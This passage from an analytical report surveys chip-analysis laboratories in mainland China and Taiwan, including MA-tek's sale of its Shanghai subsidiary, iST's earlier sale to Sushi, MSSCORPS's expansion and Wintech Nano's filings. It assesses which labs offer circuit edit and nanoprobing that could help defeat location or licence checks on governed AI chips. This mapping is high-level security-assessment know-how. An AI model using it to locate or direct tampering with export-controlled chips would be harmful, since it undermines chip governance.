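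The subsidiary's estimated 36% is also close to the 37% of revenue that comes from customers with mainland headquarters. The simplest explanation is that the mainland laboratories work mostly for mainland companies, and that few of those companies send samples to Taiwan or Japan. The figures could also match if work for foreign customers in Shanghai offset work for mainland customers elsewhere, but large amounts of both seem less likely.

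### Who the buyers are

Two buyers will share the 80%, a partnership whose name translates as Shanghai Hongjia Enterprise Management Consulting and a company named Red Peak Limited. MA-tek listed five investors in the partnership, but there may be more, because the list ends with a Chinese character that can mean "and others". MA-tek did not state who owns the five investors, so the ownership in the table below is inferred from their names and from what is generally known about the investment groups.

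| Buyer | Likely owner | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Xiamen Industrial Investment (in the partnership) | Xiamen city government | The city invests public money in local industry through companies like this |
| Xiamen Venture Capital (in the partnership) | Xiamen city government | Same as above |
| Suzhou Industrial Park Oriza Wuqi fund (in the partnership) | State-controlled manager, possibly with private money | The industrial park's government controls the Oriza group |
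| Shenzhen Kunbo Financial Management Consulting (in the partnership) | Unknown, perhaps private | No state body in the name |
| Xiamen Kunhong Investment Partnership (in the partnership) | Unknown | The name shares a character with Kunbo and another with MA-tek's Chinese name |
| Red Peak Limited (buys directly) | Unknown | The English name suggests registration outside the mainland |

Two of the investors are thus very probably state-owned, and a third is probably under state management. This doesn't establish that the state will control the laboratories. MA-tek has not disclosed how the partnership and Red Peak will divide the 80%, or how much each investor put into the partnership. In a limited partnership the general partner makes the decisions, even if its contribution is small, and MA-tek has not named the general partner. The characters shared by Kunbo's and Kunhong's names are weak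 evidence that a single sponsor set up both and arranged the deal.

*閎康出售上海子公司80%股權 加速全球布局* (中央社, Taiwan's Central News Agency, 2026) describes the buyers as a mainland Chinese investment group. If so, Red Peak may be an offshore company with mainland owners, which is a common arrangement.

Xiamen and Suzhou could easily have taken part without any interest in attacking chips, since MA-tek has sites in both cities and Chinese local governments often invest in companies that support their chip factories. Even so, state investors could make the laboratories more willing to accept a request from a Chinese government body, and these investors would have less reason than MA-tek to worry about American customers.

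### MA-tek's reasons and other explanations

MA-tek says the sale will help it allocate resources and run the group better, and that it will concentrate on advanced analysis and on laboratories elsewhere. *MA-tek sells 80% stake in Shanghai subsidiary to accelerate global expansion* (Chen, 2026) lists the United States, Japan, Europe and Southeast Asia as the places where the company wants to grow. By November the plan was narrower, and Hsieh told investors that the money would pay for expansion in Japan, extra dividends and a possible first American laboratory, which MA-tek will evaluate in the first quarter of 2027.

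The dividends make the official explanation a little less convincing, because a company that needed all the money for new laboratories would not pay part of it to shareholders. The price alone may explain the sale, since MA-tek receives more than a year's revenue in cash for most of a business that brings in about a third of its sales.

MA-tek did not cite politics in its announcement, though that is the obvious explanation for an outsider to suggest. American chip designers may be reluctant to share layout files with a laboratory group that has a large mainland business, and American or Taiwanese export rules could make that business harder to supply. MA-tek is selling its mainland laboratories while it considers opening one in the United States, which is consistent with a political motive, but it might also be following the growth in its American orders.

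Other Taiwanese laboratories have chosen differently under the same political conditions. iST sold its Shanghai business to a mainland company years earlier, whereas MSSCORPS was about to open a new Shanghai laboratory when MA-tek announced its sale, according to 聯合新聞網's *汎銓反向加碼大陸 上海實驗室8月中旬營運* (2026). Political pressure may have contributed to MA-tek's decision, but it evidently does not force every Taiwanese laboratory to leave.

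### Whether the deal has closed

The sale needs the consent of MA-tek's shareholders and of "relevant authorities", which the company did not name. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs oversees companies' investments on the mainland, so it is probably one of these authorities. In mainland China, the new shareholders would normally have to register with the market regulator, and sending the money abroad involves tax and foreign-exchange checks. The deal may also need a competition review, depending on the buyers' size. MA-tek expected to close the sale by the end of 2026.

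The sale almost certainly had not closed by the end of September. 聯合新聞網's *閎康處分大陸事業獲利翻倍 前三季每股純益9.33元* gives nine-month earnings of NT$9.33 per share before a one-off tax charge of NT$185 million, and NT$6.68 after it. The NT$2.65 difference implies about 70 million shares, and therefore a profit after the charge of about NT$466 million. Completing the NT$7.27 billion sale would very probably have added billions to that profit. The article's headline links the rise in profit to the disposal of the mainland business, but the profit is too small to include much gain from the sale.

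The tax charge arose because the Shanghai subsidiary sent accumulated earnings back to Taiwan. Sellers often take such cash out of a company before handing it over, so this was probably preparation for closing the sale. Reporting the discontinued business separately is also preparation, since accounting rules require it once a company has committed to selling a major part of its operations and expects to complete the sale within a year.

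The position after September is less clear, but the sale was probably still pending in late November. Coverage of the 20 November meeting refers to the sale as already done, but mentions no shareholder vote, official approval or closing date, and says the investors will hold 80% after completion. MA-tek then had less than six weeks to meet its own deadline. Until the deal closes, it still owns the laboratories and can decide which customers they accept.

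### What the buyers will get

MA-tek is selling shares in its Shanghai subsidiary, so most of the business passes to the buyer automatically. The subsidiary will still own its instruments, employ its staff and hold its contracts after the sale closes. MA-tek could transfer some of these out of the subsidiary beforehand, but its announcement mentions no exclusions.

The announcement lists services but not instruments, so outsiders can't tell how capable the laboratories are. Across the group, MA-tek has focused ion beams, transmission electron microscopes and the PHEMOS-X, which detects the faint light a working chip gives off where current leaks. It has not disclosed how many of these are on the mainland or how old they are. The announcement also doesn't mention circuit edit, but a laboratory might include that under failure analysis, so the omission is weaker evidence than EAG's detailed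 list for its Shanghai site.

The engineers are probably worth more than the machines. A buyer can order a microscope, subject to export rules, but engineers usually need years of practice to prepare a sample from an advanced chip without ruining it. Staff can resign after a sale, and MA-tek may move some of its best people to Taiwan or Japan. The company has not published the number of mainland employees or any agreement to keep them.

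The sale could also transfer customers' files, which may include their chip layouts. The Shanghai subsidiary will normally keep its files unless a customer's contract requires it to return or delete them. Files on the parent company's computers in Taiwan will not transfer with the shares. The mainland laboratories seem to work mostly for mainland companies, so they probably hold few layout files for American AI chips. But laboratory groups sometimes send overflow work between sites, and MA-tek has not explained how it keeps customers' files separate.

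Some of the software may be harder to transfer. Instrument makers usually license the programs that run their machines, and a licence can require the maker's consent when a company changes hands. MA-tek itself may also own the system that the mainland laboratories use to track samples and store reports, in which case it would have to sell it, license it or let the buyers replace it. Maintenance contracts matter too, because an advanced electron microscope soon becomes unreliable without the maker's engineers and spare parts.

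Training and technical support are the hardest to assess. 魏 reported that MA-tek will account for its remaining 20% stake by the equity method, so it will record a fifth of the subsidiary's profit and none of its revenue. Companies use this method when they expect significant influence over a business without control, often through a seat on the board. MA-tek may therefore keep some say in how the laboratories operate. It will also profit if they do well, so it has a reason to keep training their engineers and passing on new techniques, as far as Taiwan's export rules allow. MA-tek has not published any agreement to do so, or any agreement that the laboratories will keep refusing the customers MA-tek refuses now.

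## iST and MSSCORPS in mainland China

MA-tek is not the first Taiwanese laboratory company to sell its mainland business. iST (Integrated Service Technology, 宜特科技), founded in 1994, sold its Shanghai subsidiary to a Chinese company at the end of 2019. The subsidiary still operates, so its record since the sale helps show what may happen to MA-tek's laboratories. MSSCORPS (汎銓), another Taiwanese firm, is instead adding laboratories on the mainland.

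### iST's sale to Suzhou Sushi

The buyer was Suzhou Sushi Testing Group (苏试试验), a Shenzhen-listed company that built its business on machines that shake, heat and freeze products to test whether they survive. According to 苏试试验's *2019 年年度报告* (2020), Sushi agreed to buy 100% of Shanghai iST for RMB 280 million, about US$40 million at the time. Its board approved the purchase on 27 September 2019 and its shareholders on 15 October. Shanghai iST registered the change of owner on 24 December, although Sushi still owed the purchase money at year-end.

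The price was more than three times Sushi's net profit for 2019. The company had tested parts and finished products for carmakers, shipbuilders and aircraft companies, but had no chip-analysis business. It told shareholders that the purchase filled that gap.

Shanghai iST owned three other companies, one each in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing, and had sales offices in cities including Tianjin, Xiamen, Chengdu and Xi'an. Sushi bought Shanghai iST itself, so it acquired all of these and iST kept no share in any of them. It is unclear whether iST owns anything else on the mainland.

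It is also unclear whether iST agreed to stay out of the market. Buyers often insist on a non-compete clause, because the seller knows the customers and could otherwise open a competing laboratory. Sushi, the buyer, mentions no such clause in its account of the deal. Sushi is also the only source for the price and dates, but as a listed company it has little freedom to misstate them.

iST remains a substantial laboratory company in Taiwan. 宜特科技's *114年度徵才活動* (2025), a recruiting sheet for a university job fair, gives an address in Hsinchu and a workforce of 1,000, and puts circuit edit first in its list of services. Two companies with different owners therefore sell chip analysis under the name 宜特, one in Taiwan and one on the mainland. A chip designer checking where its samples might end up would need to know which of them it was dealing with.

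### The customers that Sushi acquired

Sushi's annual report names 26 of Shanghai iST's customers. They include Huawei and its chip-design arm HiSilicon, the AI-chip designer Cambricon, the foundry SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. The report also names Qualcomm and Apple's Chinese business. It does not name Nvidia, but Sushi presented the names as examples, so the list may be incomplete.

The customer list suggests a possible reason for the sale. In May 2019, four months before Sushi's board approved the purchase, the United States put Huawei and HiSilicon on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. It added SMIC in 2020, and YMTC and Cambricon in 2022. iST could not have foreseen all these listings, and it may have sold for ordinary commercial reasons. But if it had kept the subsidiary, it would now own a laboratory with several important customers under American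 restrictions, while trying to win work from American chip designers in Taiwan.

Sushi has less reason to worry about American opinion. In the same report, it names China's state-owned aviation, shipbuilding and electronics groups among the main customers of its testing services. These groups make military equipment and civilian products. Sushi itself is privately controlled. Its chairman, Zhong Qionghua, controls it through a company that held 30% of its shares in June 2026.

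Private control is therefore a poor guide to how close a laboratory is to the state. The customer list shows only that a Chinese defence company wanting help with a foreign AI chip could ask a supplier that already tests its equipment. Sushi has not reported any such work, though it would be unlikely to advertise it.

### What Sushi's laboratory sells today

The subsidiary, which Sushi has renamed Sushi iST (苏试宜特), sells circuit edit. 苏试试验's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026) lists circuit edit first among Sushi's chip services, followed by failure analysis, reliability tests and materials analysis. Sushi iST's profile at SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, lists the services in the same order. Sushi did not mention circuit edit when it described the business in 2019, but it may have counted it as failure analysis.

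EAG's Shanghai laboratory probably does not offer circuit edit, but a customer in the city can order an edit from a local company without exporting the chip or dealing with a laboratory that follows American arms-export rules.

Sushi does not state which process nodes it can edit, so it is unclear whether it could edit a current AI chip. Editing a 40 nm washing-machine controller is routine on a fairly old instrument. EAG describes edits at 14 nm as a normal service and claims some at 7 nm, while Nvidia's current AI chips are made on still denser processes. Laboratories like to advertise their smallest node, so the omission may mean that Sushi's limit is unimpressive, but a report to shareholders is unlikely to include such a detail.

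The customer list is a little more evidence that Sushi iST has edited 7 nm chips, but it does not settle the question. HiSilicon was already designing 7 nm processors in 2019, and Chinese foundries have since made AI chips at roughly that node. A laboratory that serves Chinese AI-chip designers has a commercial reason to learn to edit at 7 nm. But large designers often split their work among several laboratories, and HiSilicon may have sent Shanghai iST nothing more demanding than reliability tests.

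Sushi also offers what it calls physical destructive analysis of chips from advanced processes, and fine cutting with dual-beam instruments of the kind that EAG installed in Shanghai. Both services are further signs that the laboratory handles modern chips, but they normally destroy the sample, so they provide little evidence of whether the laboratory can alter a chip and keep it working.

### Six years under a mainland owner

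The laboratory business has done reasonably well since the sale. Sushi's revenue from chip analysis was RMB 171 million in the first half of 2026, nearly 11% more than a year earlier and about 16% of the group's total. The gross margin on this work rose by 5.5 percentage points to 42%. Sushi attributes the growth to earlier investment and says new capacity is still coming into use at its three chip laboratories in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Suzhou.

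Sushi iST's own revenue was slightly higher, at RMB 198 million, presumably because the subsidiary also does work that Sushi counts under other headings. This allows a rough comparison with the business that MA-tek is selling. MA-tek's mainland subsidiary took in an estimated NT$1.72 billion in nine months. At the exchange rate implied by the sale price, about NT$4.78 to the renminbi, its revenue for an average six months would be

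(1,720 × 6/9) / 4.78 = RMB 240 million.

Sushi iST is therefore about four-fifths as large. If MA-tek completes its sale, two of the bigger chip laboratories that Taiwanese companies built on the mainland will have mainland owners.

Sushi's experience suggests that such a laboratory can keep its range of services after its Taiwanese parent has gone. It doesn't show that the laboratory stays at the technical frontier, because revenue can grow with the number of Chinese chip companies even if the hardest samples go elsewhere. Sushi names AI computing as a target, along with car electronics and optical links between chips, but gives no figure for revenue from AI chips. Its staff have helped write several standards for testing car chips, so car chips may account for more of its work than AI chips do.

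Sushi expects work from large AI processors that combine several dies in one package, because defects can be hidden between the layers and engineers have to test the dies together. It also writes that high-bandwidth memory requires special equipment for preparing samples. MA-tek reports the same trends in Taiwan, and Sushi evidently expects Chinese designers to bring it similar problems.

The government treats the laboratory as part of the chip industry. Since 2024, Sushi's chip subsidiaries in Shanghai and Shenzhen have received an extra deduction from value-added tax under a policy for chip companies. The deduction was worth about RMB 1.4 million in the first half of 2026, compared with a net profit of RMB 24 million at Sushi iST. The benefit is modest and isn't evidence of state direction.

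The engineers were probably harder to keep than the microscopes. 格隆匯's *蘇試試驗(300416.SZ)擬出讓上海宜特10%股權用以股權激勵* describes Sushi's plan to transfer 10% of the subsidiary to its key staff for RMB 4 million. At the price Sushi paid iST, that stake was worth RMB 28 million, seven times what the staff would have paid. A company doesn't normally give such a discount to people it can easily replace. MA-tek's buyers may need to make a similar offer.

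### MSSCORPS expands

When MA-tek announced its sale on 31 July 2026, 聯合新聞網 asked the chairman of MSSCORPS, 柳紀綸, about his company's plans. He declined to comment on MA-tek's decision, but said that MSSCORPS's materials-analysis revenue in China had doubled from a year earlier. Its mainland business had started in Nanjing and expanded to Shenzhen and then Shanghai. The company planned to finish moving equipment into the Shanghai laboratory by the end of July and open it in mid-August, though it may have opened later.

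The company's Chinese customers are mainly chipmakers and developers of chipmaking equipment, which explains why it wants a laboratory close to them. For example, an equipment company might be developing a machine that coats wafers with a film a few nanometres thick. Its engineers coat a test wafer, send a piece to the laboratory, and learn from an electron microscope image whether the film is even. They then adjust the machine and try again. If they repeat this 30 times, and shipping the samples to Taiwan adds three days to each round, the work takes 90 days longer. MSSCORPS says that the expansion in Shanghai has made it much faster at taking orders and supporting customers.

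MSSCORPS earned 15–20% of its revenue outside Taiwan, including on the mainland, at the end of 2024 and about 25–30% by the summer of 2026. The company expected more than 30% for 2026 as a whole and was working towards 38–40%. It did not give the mainland's share, but called the mainland the main source of its recent overseas revenue and profit.

The mainland therefore supplies less than 30% of MSSCORPS's revenue, compared with an estimated 36% at MA-tek. MA-tek is leaving even though it depends more on the mainland, while MSSCORPS is moving in. This makes it harder to argue that Taiwanese laboratories leave or stay according to how much business they have there. The price a buyer offers may matter more, and MSSCORPS has not announced any offer for its mainland laboratories.

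Growth in AI has helped MSSCORPS at home too. *Msscorps posts record 2Q revenue on AI and chip testing demand* (Chen, 2026) reported record revenue for June and the first half of the year. On 6 July the company said its board had approved a sale of new shares, partly to expand an "AI chip analysis platform". The money will also pay for equipment to test silicon photonics (chips that send data as light) and for mass production of tools MSSCORPS has developed itself. If it sells those tools to other laboratories, some of its techniques will spread beyond its own sites.

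### Materials analysis and its mainland rivals

MSSCORPS claims that its mainland competitors concentrate on failure and reliability analysis and do proportionately less materials analysis. It has an interest in saying so, since this makes its own speciality sound scarce. Sushi's description of its business is compatible with the claim. Sushi offers electron microscopy and prepares very thin samples, but its work on car-chip standards suggests a focus on reliability. It doesn't publish a breakdown of its chip revenue by service.

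Materials analysis is the least useful of the main services to someone attacking a governed chip, because it reveals how the foundry built the layers but little about what the circuits do. Failure analysis is more useful, because its engineers trace signals, find particular transistors and sometimes keep the chip running while they work. If MSSCORPS is right, mainland companies are relatively strong in failure analysis, and the Taiwanese company opening in Shanghai would mostly be adding materials analysis.

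MSSCORPS's choice also leaves it responsible for its mainland laboratories. Its management in Taiwan can turn customers away, and the company has customers and shareholders outside the mainland to consider when deciding whether to do so. iST gave up that responsibility in 2019 and now has no say in which customers the Shanghai laboratory accepts.

### What a laboratory knows about its customers' chips

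A laboratory can learn things about a chip that an outsider would find very hard to discover. Suppose the designer of a governed chip asks a laboratory to find a fault in the circuit that checks the chip's licence. The laboratory may need the layout of that part of the chip, the signals that put it into test mode, and a description of what the circuit should do. An outsider who bought the chip on the open market would have none of this and might have to search for the circuit one small delayering window at a time.

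The designer can reduce the risk by sending only the relevant part of the layout and by choosing a design that stays secure after a leak. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. A layout file normally contains no per-chip keys, because manufacturers add them after making each chip. A stolen file is therefore most dangerous if it reveals a design flaw that all the chips share.

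A designer may also ask the laboratory to keep its work apart from other customers' work, with a locked room, named engineers and a computer that other sites cannot reach. It is unclear whether Sushi iST or MSSCORPS does this for AI-chip designers. MSSCORPS's "AI chip analysis platform" could include a separate area with its own staff, or it could be only a collection of instruments. Sushi says its laboratories in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Suzhou have different specialities, but mentions no space reserved for particular customers. Specialisation may make separation harder, because the right instrument for a Shenzhen customer's chip might be in Shanghai.

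iST in Taiwan tells recruits that they can rotate between departments. This is good training, and it also means that more people see more customers' chips over the years, unless the company restricts which projects they join. iST could well have such restrictions, since a job advertisement would hardly mention them.

Sushi iST has a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. To get one, a company has to assess the risks to its information, choose measures against them and let outside auditors check that it follows its own system. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. The standard doesn't require a laboratory to give each customer a separate room, so a designer would have to read the certificate's scope and inspect the laboratory before relying on it.

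Certificates are also poor evidence of how often employees break the rules. An engineer with legitimate access can photograph a screen, copy a file or remember where a circuit is, and take that knowledge to a new employer. Court judgments would be better evidence, but the lawsuits that companies report to shareholders are an incomplete record. Sushi reported no major lawsuits in the first half of 2026 and RMB 926,100 of smaller unresolved claims across the whole group, without describing what they were about. A prosecution of a single employee might not appear in such a report. A customer that discovers a leak may also prefer to settle privately, because a public case would reveal to competitors what the laboratory had been working on.

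## Wintech Nano, a mainland Chinese laboratory seen through its filings

Wintech Nano (胜科纳米), based in Suzhou, does little except analyse chips, so its accounts are a more direct guide to the trade than those of Sushi, which earns only about a sixth of its revenue from chip analysis. The company dates from August 2012 and listed on the Shanghai stock exchange on 25 March 2025, according to the notes to its 2025 accounts.

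Wintech Nano's revenue in 2025 was RMB 529.5 million (roughly US$75 million), up 27.5% from 2024, according to a summary of its annual report (胜科纳米, 2026). Mainland sales accounted for RMB 466.9 million. MA-tek's mainland subsidiary takes in about RMB 480 million a year at its 2026 rate, so the two businesses are similar in size. Wintech lists laboratories in Suzhou, Nanjing, Shenzhen, Qingdao, Beijing, Fujian province and Singapore.

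Wintech Nano's chairman, Li Xiaomin, owns 39.4% of the shares, and two shareholders that act with him bring the total to 50.4%. A fund named after the Suzhou Industrial Park holds 4.3%, and a Qingdao investment partnership holds 1.4%. Their names suggest local-government money, which some buyers of MA-tek's laboratories likely have too. But Li's group can outvote all the other shareholders combined, so he has final authority over what kinds of customer the company accepts.

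### Circuit edit, nanoprobing and the rest of the catalogue

Wintech sells circuit edit, which it lists as 芯片线路修改 (literally "chip circuit modification") under failure analysis, along with delayering and focused ion beam work. MA-tek may also have counted circuit edit as failure analysis when it described the mainland laboratories it is selling.

Wintech also offers to measure the electrical properties of single transistors. On an old chip, an engineer can do this by depositing metal pads with an ion beam and touching them with ordinary needles. The transistors on a recent chip are too small and close together for that, and require nanoprobes. Wintech's summary does not mention nanoprobes, but the laboratory very probably has them, since it offers to measure single transistors and specialises in advanced chips.

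Wintech's engineers can also look for heat or faint light from a running chip. Or they can scan it with an infrared laser and record where the heating changes the current, which often reveals a bad connection. These methods locate activity inside a chip without cutting it, and the chip normally survives.

Wintech's materials analysis includes transmission electron microscopy and the ion-based detection of trace impurities with which Charles Evans started EAG. It also offers reliability tests, but these bring in little money. Wintech earned about RMB 454 million from failure and materials analysis on the mainland in 2025, which leaves

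466.9 − 454 = about RMB 13 million

for reliability tests and everything else, or less than 3% of mainland sales.

Wintech hardly depends on reliability tests, which is at odds with MSSCORPS's claim that its mainland competitors concentrate on failure and reliability analysis. But Wintech reports failure and materials analysis as a single figure, so MSSCORPS could still be right that mainland companies do proportionately less materials analysis.

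### What "3 nm" probably means

Wintech writes that its analysis of advanced chips extends to 3 nm. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips on a process from its 5 nm family and the newer Rubin chips at 3 nm, so the claimed range includes both generations.

Wintech does not say which service the 3 nm figure applies to, though. Imaging a slice of a 3 nm chip is much easier than measuring one of its transistors, and editing a circuit while keeping the chip working is even harder.

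Wintech's "3 nm" figure, which appears in a general statement about its analysis, most likely refers to imaging and perhaps to some transistor measurements. Even EAG claims circuit edits only down to 7 nm, so it would be surprising if Wintech could edit at 3 nm and mentioned it only in that statement. Wintech may be able to edit chips at 7 nm or 14 nm, but the figure is not evidence that it can.

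If the claim is true in any sense, Wintech has worked on chips made outside the mainland, because no mainland foundry is known to mass-produce at 3 nm. Such samples need not be secret or smuggled, since Chinese designers have ordered 3 nm chips from Taiwan and phones with 3 nm processors have been on sale since 2023. But if Wintech does work on such chips, a foreign-made processor on one of its engineers' benches would not seem unusual.

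Wintech is also investing in AI-chip analysis. In the first quarter of 2026 its research spending rose 32% to RMB 17.3 million. The company attributes much of the increase to a "fifth-generation" line for analysing high-end memory and 算力芯片 (computing chips), a term that Chinese companies mostly use for AI processors. It also hired senior researchers. The obvious customers for this line are Chinese AI-chip designers, who need to find defects in their own chips, which have no American location check to defeat. Even so, learning to open and measure one large AI processor teaches an engineer much of what is needed to do the same with another.

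Wintech writes that technical standards in the mainland industry still trail those of developed countries and that highly skilled people are scarce. This supports its argument that the business is hard for newcomers to enter, but it is still an unflattering thing to tell investors.

### Customers

Wintech says it has served more than 2,000 customers since it started. They include chip designers, foundries, packaging companies, makers of materials and equipment, and companies that build chips into finished products. Foreign sales made up nearly 12% of revenue in 2025, and Wintech mentions Southeast Asia in particular.

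Sushi named 26 customers when it bought Shanghai iST, but Wintech names none in its annual summary. It refers there only to "leading companies" in the industry and does not state how much revenue comes from the largest. A laboratory that earned a third of its revenue from one customer would find it hard to refuse that customer an unusual job. A laboratory with 2,000 customers of similar size could turn any of them away and lose little revenue, but it would know less about each one.

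The accounts contain one hint that large customers matter. At the end of 2025, customers had paid Wintech RMB 3.2 million for work it had not yet done. Three months later the figure was RMB 26.8 million. The increase equals about 18% of the quarter's revenue, and one or a few big orders would explain it more easily than hundreds of small customers all paying early. Wintech attributes its strong cash flow that quarter to higher revenue and better debt collection, but these advance payments are large enough to account for the whole improvement over the previous year. The accounts do not include who made the payments or what they were for.

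Wintech finds customers through direct approaches, referrals and conferences, and its salespeople negotiate prices from an internal price list. They keep a basic information sheet on each customer to track its changing needs. How long a customer gets to pay depends on its finances, reputation, payment method and history with the company, which are the usual things a supplier checks to judge whether it will be paid. The sheets may also record who owns the customer or where a sample came from, but Wintech mentions them only when describing how it sells.

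Wintech describes much stricter checks by customers on laboratories. It says that before placing a first order, big chip companies examine a laboratory's capacity, technical level and quality, and that they care a great deal about confidentiality. They also usually expect official accreditation. China's national accreditation body has accredited Wintech for more than 90 tests, which is evidence that it performs those tests competently, but the accreditation does not cover who its customers are. Customers are stricter for ordinary commercial reasons. The laboratory's main risk is an unpaid bill, while a customer hands over its secrets and may lose a great deal if the laboratory is careless.

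Wintech pays other laboratories to do part of its work when it is short of machine time, and for a small number of jobs beyond its abilities, so some samples probably leave its own laboratories. The second laboratory may know only that the sample came from Wintech, and any check on the original customer depends on what Wintech asked them.

Wintech wants more chip companies to rely entirely on outside laboratories, a model it calls "Labless" by analogy with "fabless" companies, which design chips and leave manufacturing to a foundry. Apart from the cost of instruments, its main argument is that engineers in a company's own laboratory know only their part of the process. For example, an engineer at a packaging company may not recognise a defect that the foundry caused, while a contract laboratory sees faults from every stage. The argument is self-interested but reasonable. If Chinese chip companies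 accept it, more of the country's best instruments and most experienced analysts will be in laboratories that accept outside customers.

### New instruments and falling profits

Wintech's revenue has grown every year since 2023, but its profit has fallen.

| Period | Revenue (RMB million) | Net profit (RMB million) | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 394.0 | 98.5 | 25.0% |
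| 2024 | 415.3 | 81.2 | 19.5% |
| 2025 | 529.5 | 61.9 | 11.7% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 132.4 | 7.4 | 5.6% |

In its first-quarter 2026 report, Wintech blames research spending and the cost of its new headquarters and instruments. Its buildings, instruments and other fixed assets had a book value of RMB 1.24 billion at the end of March, more than twice its 2025 revenue. It had RMB 729 million in long-term loans.

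Accounting rules spread the price of an instrument over its useful life, which Wintech puts at three to ten years for machinery. For example, an ion beam instrument that costs RMB 20 million and lasts ten years would add RMB 2 million to costs each year, whether or not anyone uses it. That is RMB 2,000 an hour if the instrument runs for 1,000 hours a year, and RMB 500 an hour if it runs for 4,000. Once the laboratory has bought the instrument, an extra job costs little more than the operator's time and some supplies, so nearly all of the fee is profit.

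A laboratory in this position has a strong reason to fill its machines and would welcome a customer who offered to pay well for several weeks of ion beam time. This is true of any laboratory that has just expanded, and it does not mean that Wintech would accept illegal work. The company is also not desperate for money, since its operations brought in RMB 203 million in cash in 2025. Depreciation lowered its reported profit that year but used no cash.

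Wintech's summary does not identify the makers of its instruments. American, Japanese and European companies dominate the market for the best electron microscopes and ion beam instruments, so Wintech probably depends on imported machines for its hardest work. If foreign governments stopped the sale of new instruments, Wintech could keep using the ones it has, so losing parts and repairs would hurt it sooner. Wintech lists ion sources, which produce the beam in a focused ion beam instrument, among the supplies it buys regularly. The usual gallium type wears out after weeks or months, depending on use. A laboratory can keep spares, but it can't edit circuits for long without a supplier.

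In its discussion of the industry, Wintech treats China's drive to make its own chips as a source of business, because more Chinese designs mean more prototypes with faults to find. Foreign export controls make instruments harder to buy, but they could also bring in customers, because Chinese companies that cannot buy American AI chips have more reason to develop their own. Wintech does not discuss these controls in its account of the industry, and refers readers to the full annual report for its risk factors.

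Engineers are the other scarce resource. 胜科纳米's *2026年限制性股票激励计划（草案）摘要公告* (2026) describes a plan to let ten directors, managers and key technical staff buy 3.32 million shares at RMB 13.35 each. The ten make up 1.06% of the workforce, which implies about 940 employees. The plan covers both foreign and Chinese staff. Sushi made a similar offer to its key staff after it bought Shanghai iST, and both companies evidently worry about losing such people.

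### The share issue and the Singapore laboratory

In April 2026 Wintech's board approved a plan to raise up to RMB 1.206 billion, more than twice the previous year's revenue, for four projects. The company would sell new shares to no more than 35 selected investors, such as fund managers and insurers (胜科纳米, *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票预案*, 2026). On 11 August the board removed one of the projects, a laboratory and research centre in Singapore.

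| Project | Share money in April plan (RMB million) | Share money in August plan (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|
| New laboratory in Qingdao | 479.3 | 479.3 |
| Expansion of the Suzhou headquarters | 472.8 | 472.8 |
| Laboratory and research centre in Singapore | 172.4 | 0 |
| AI model for chip analysis | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Total | 1,206.0 | 1,033.6 |

Wintech explained in 胜科纳米's *关于2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票预案及相关文件修订情况说明的公告* (2026) that it did not want the time needed to approve an overseas investment to delay the share issue. A mainland company that builds something abroad normally has to go through the planning and commerce authorities and register the transfer of foreign currency. With Singapore in the plan, a delay in approval could also have held up the money for Qingdao and Suzhou.

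Wintech says it will still build the Singapore centre, with its own money and funds it raises separately. Its stated reason for the change is plausible, since only the source of the money changed and Wintech left the other projects as they were. Foreign export rules or doubts about demand in Singapore could also have played a part, but Wintech mentions neither. If it had given up on Singapore, it could have cancelled the project, although a promise to build later is easy to make.

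Wintech may have difficulty paying for its Singapore centre. The project would cost RMB 172 million, and at the end of March the company had RMB 143 million in cash for all its needs. It could use some of the cash its operations bring in each year, or borrow more, but either would compete with its spending on the mainland. The centre will probably open later or start smaller than the company planned in April.

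Wintech already has a Singapore laboratory, and a larger one would have given it more capacity in a place where foreign chip companies may be more willing to send samples. It would also have put more of its instruments and staff under Singapore's jurisdiction. Under the August plan, all the money raised from shares goes to projects on the mainland.

The Qingdao laboratory is the largest of these. 胜科纳米's *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集资金使用可行性分析报告* (2026) gives its total cost as RMB 505 million, including RMB 26 million from other sources, and allows two years for construction. A wholly owned subsidiary, Qingdao Sheng'an Semiconductor Technology, will build it and buy the instruments. The laboratory should be ready in 2028 or soon after if the work starts on time and Wintech can obtain the instruments and find people to operate them.

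The AI project is much cheaper but could help with the shortage of people. Wintech argues that methods based on staff experience can't keep up with the growing amount of data from chip analysis. A model that recognised defects in images would let less experienced engineers do more of the interpretation, though someone would still have to prepare the sample without ruining it. The obvious source of training data is the images Wintech has taken of customers' chips. A chip designer would want to know whether Wintech trains the model on images of its chips, and whether details of its circuits could turn up in work for someone else.

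In August the share issue still needed a review by the Shanghai stock exchange and registration with China's securities regulator. Wintech may sell up to 121 million new shares, equal to 30% of its shares before the issue. If it sells them all and Li's group buys none, the group's stake will fall from 50.4% to about 39%. Li would probably keep control, because the new shares would be spread among as many as 35 investors, but he could no longer outvote all other shareholders combined.

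## How many laboratories operate in mainland China

At least four companies sell chip failure analysis to outside customers in mainland China, and the real number is probably a few dozen. Far fewer sell the services most useful to someone attacking a governed chip. Only Wintech Nano clearly and publicly claims to offer both circuit edit and nanoprobing on the mainland, and it has not said how small a process node it can edit.

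### Rules for the count

A company counts if it has a laboratory on the mainland and accepts samples from outside customers. A parent and its subsidiaries count as one company. A site is a city where the company has a laboratory, so two buildings in Suzhou are one site. Sales offices do not count as sites.

The widest group contains every firm that sells any chip failure analysis. A narrower group also sells delayering and focused ion beam work. The narrowest offers both circuit edit and nanoprobing at 7 nm or below.

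The 7 nm limit matters because Chinese companies use "advanced" loosely. 胜科纳米 (2026), Wintech's annual report summary, puts the boundary between mature and advanced processes at 28 nm. By that definition, a laboratory that edits 22 nm car chips works on advanced nodes. Nvidia's current AI chips are denser than 7 nm, so even the 7 nm limit may include laboratories that can't work on them.

A firm is "documented" in a group if it states in a company page, filing or trade directory that its mainland laboratories offer the service. It is "probable" if its general business makes the service likely. This distinction affects the Taiwanese firms most. The trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis publishes a directory of laboratories. Its February 2019 entry for MSSCORPS listed circuit edit and nanoprobing, and its February 2023 entry for MA-tek listed both services, delayering and chip reverse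 engineering. But these entries list only addresses in Taiwan, and neither company is known to have the same instruments on the mainland.

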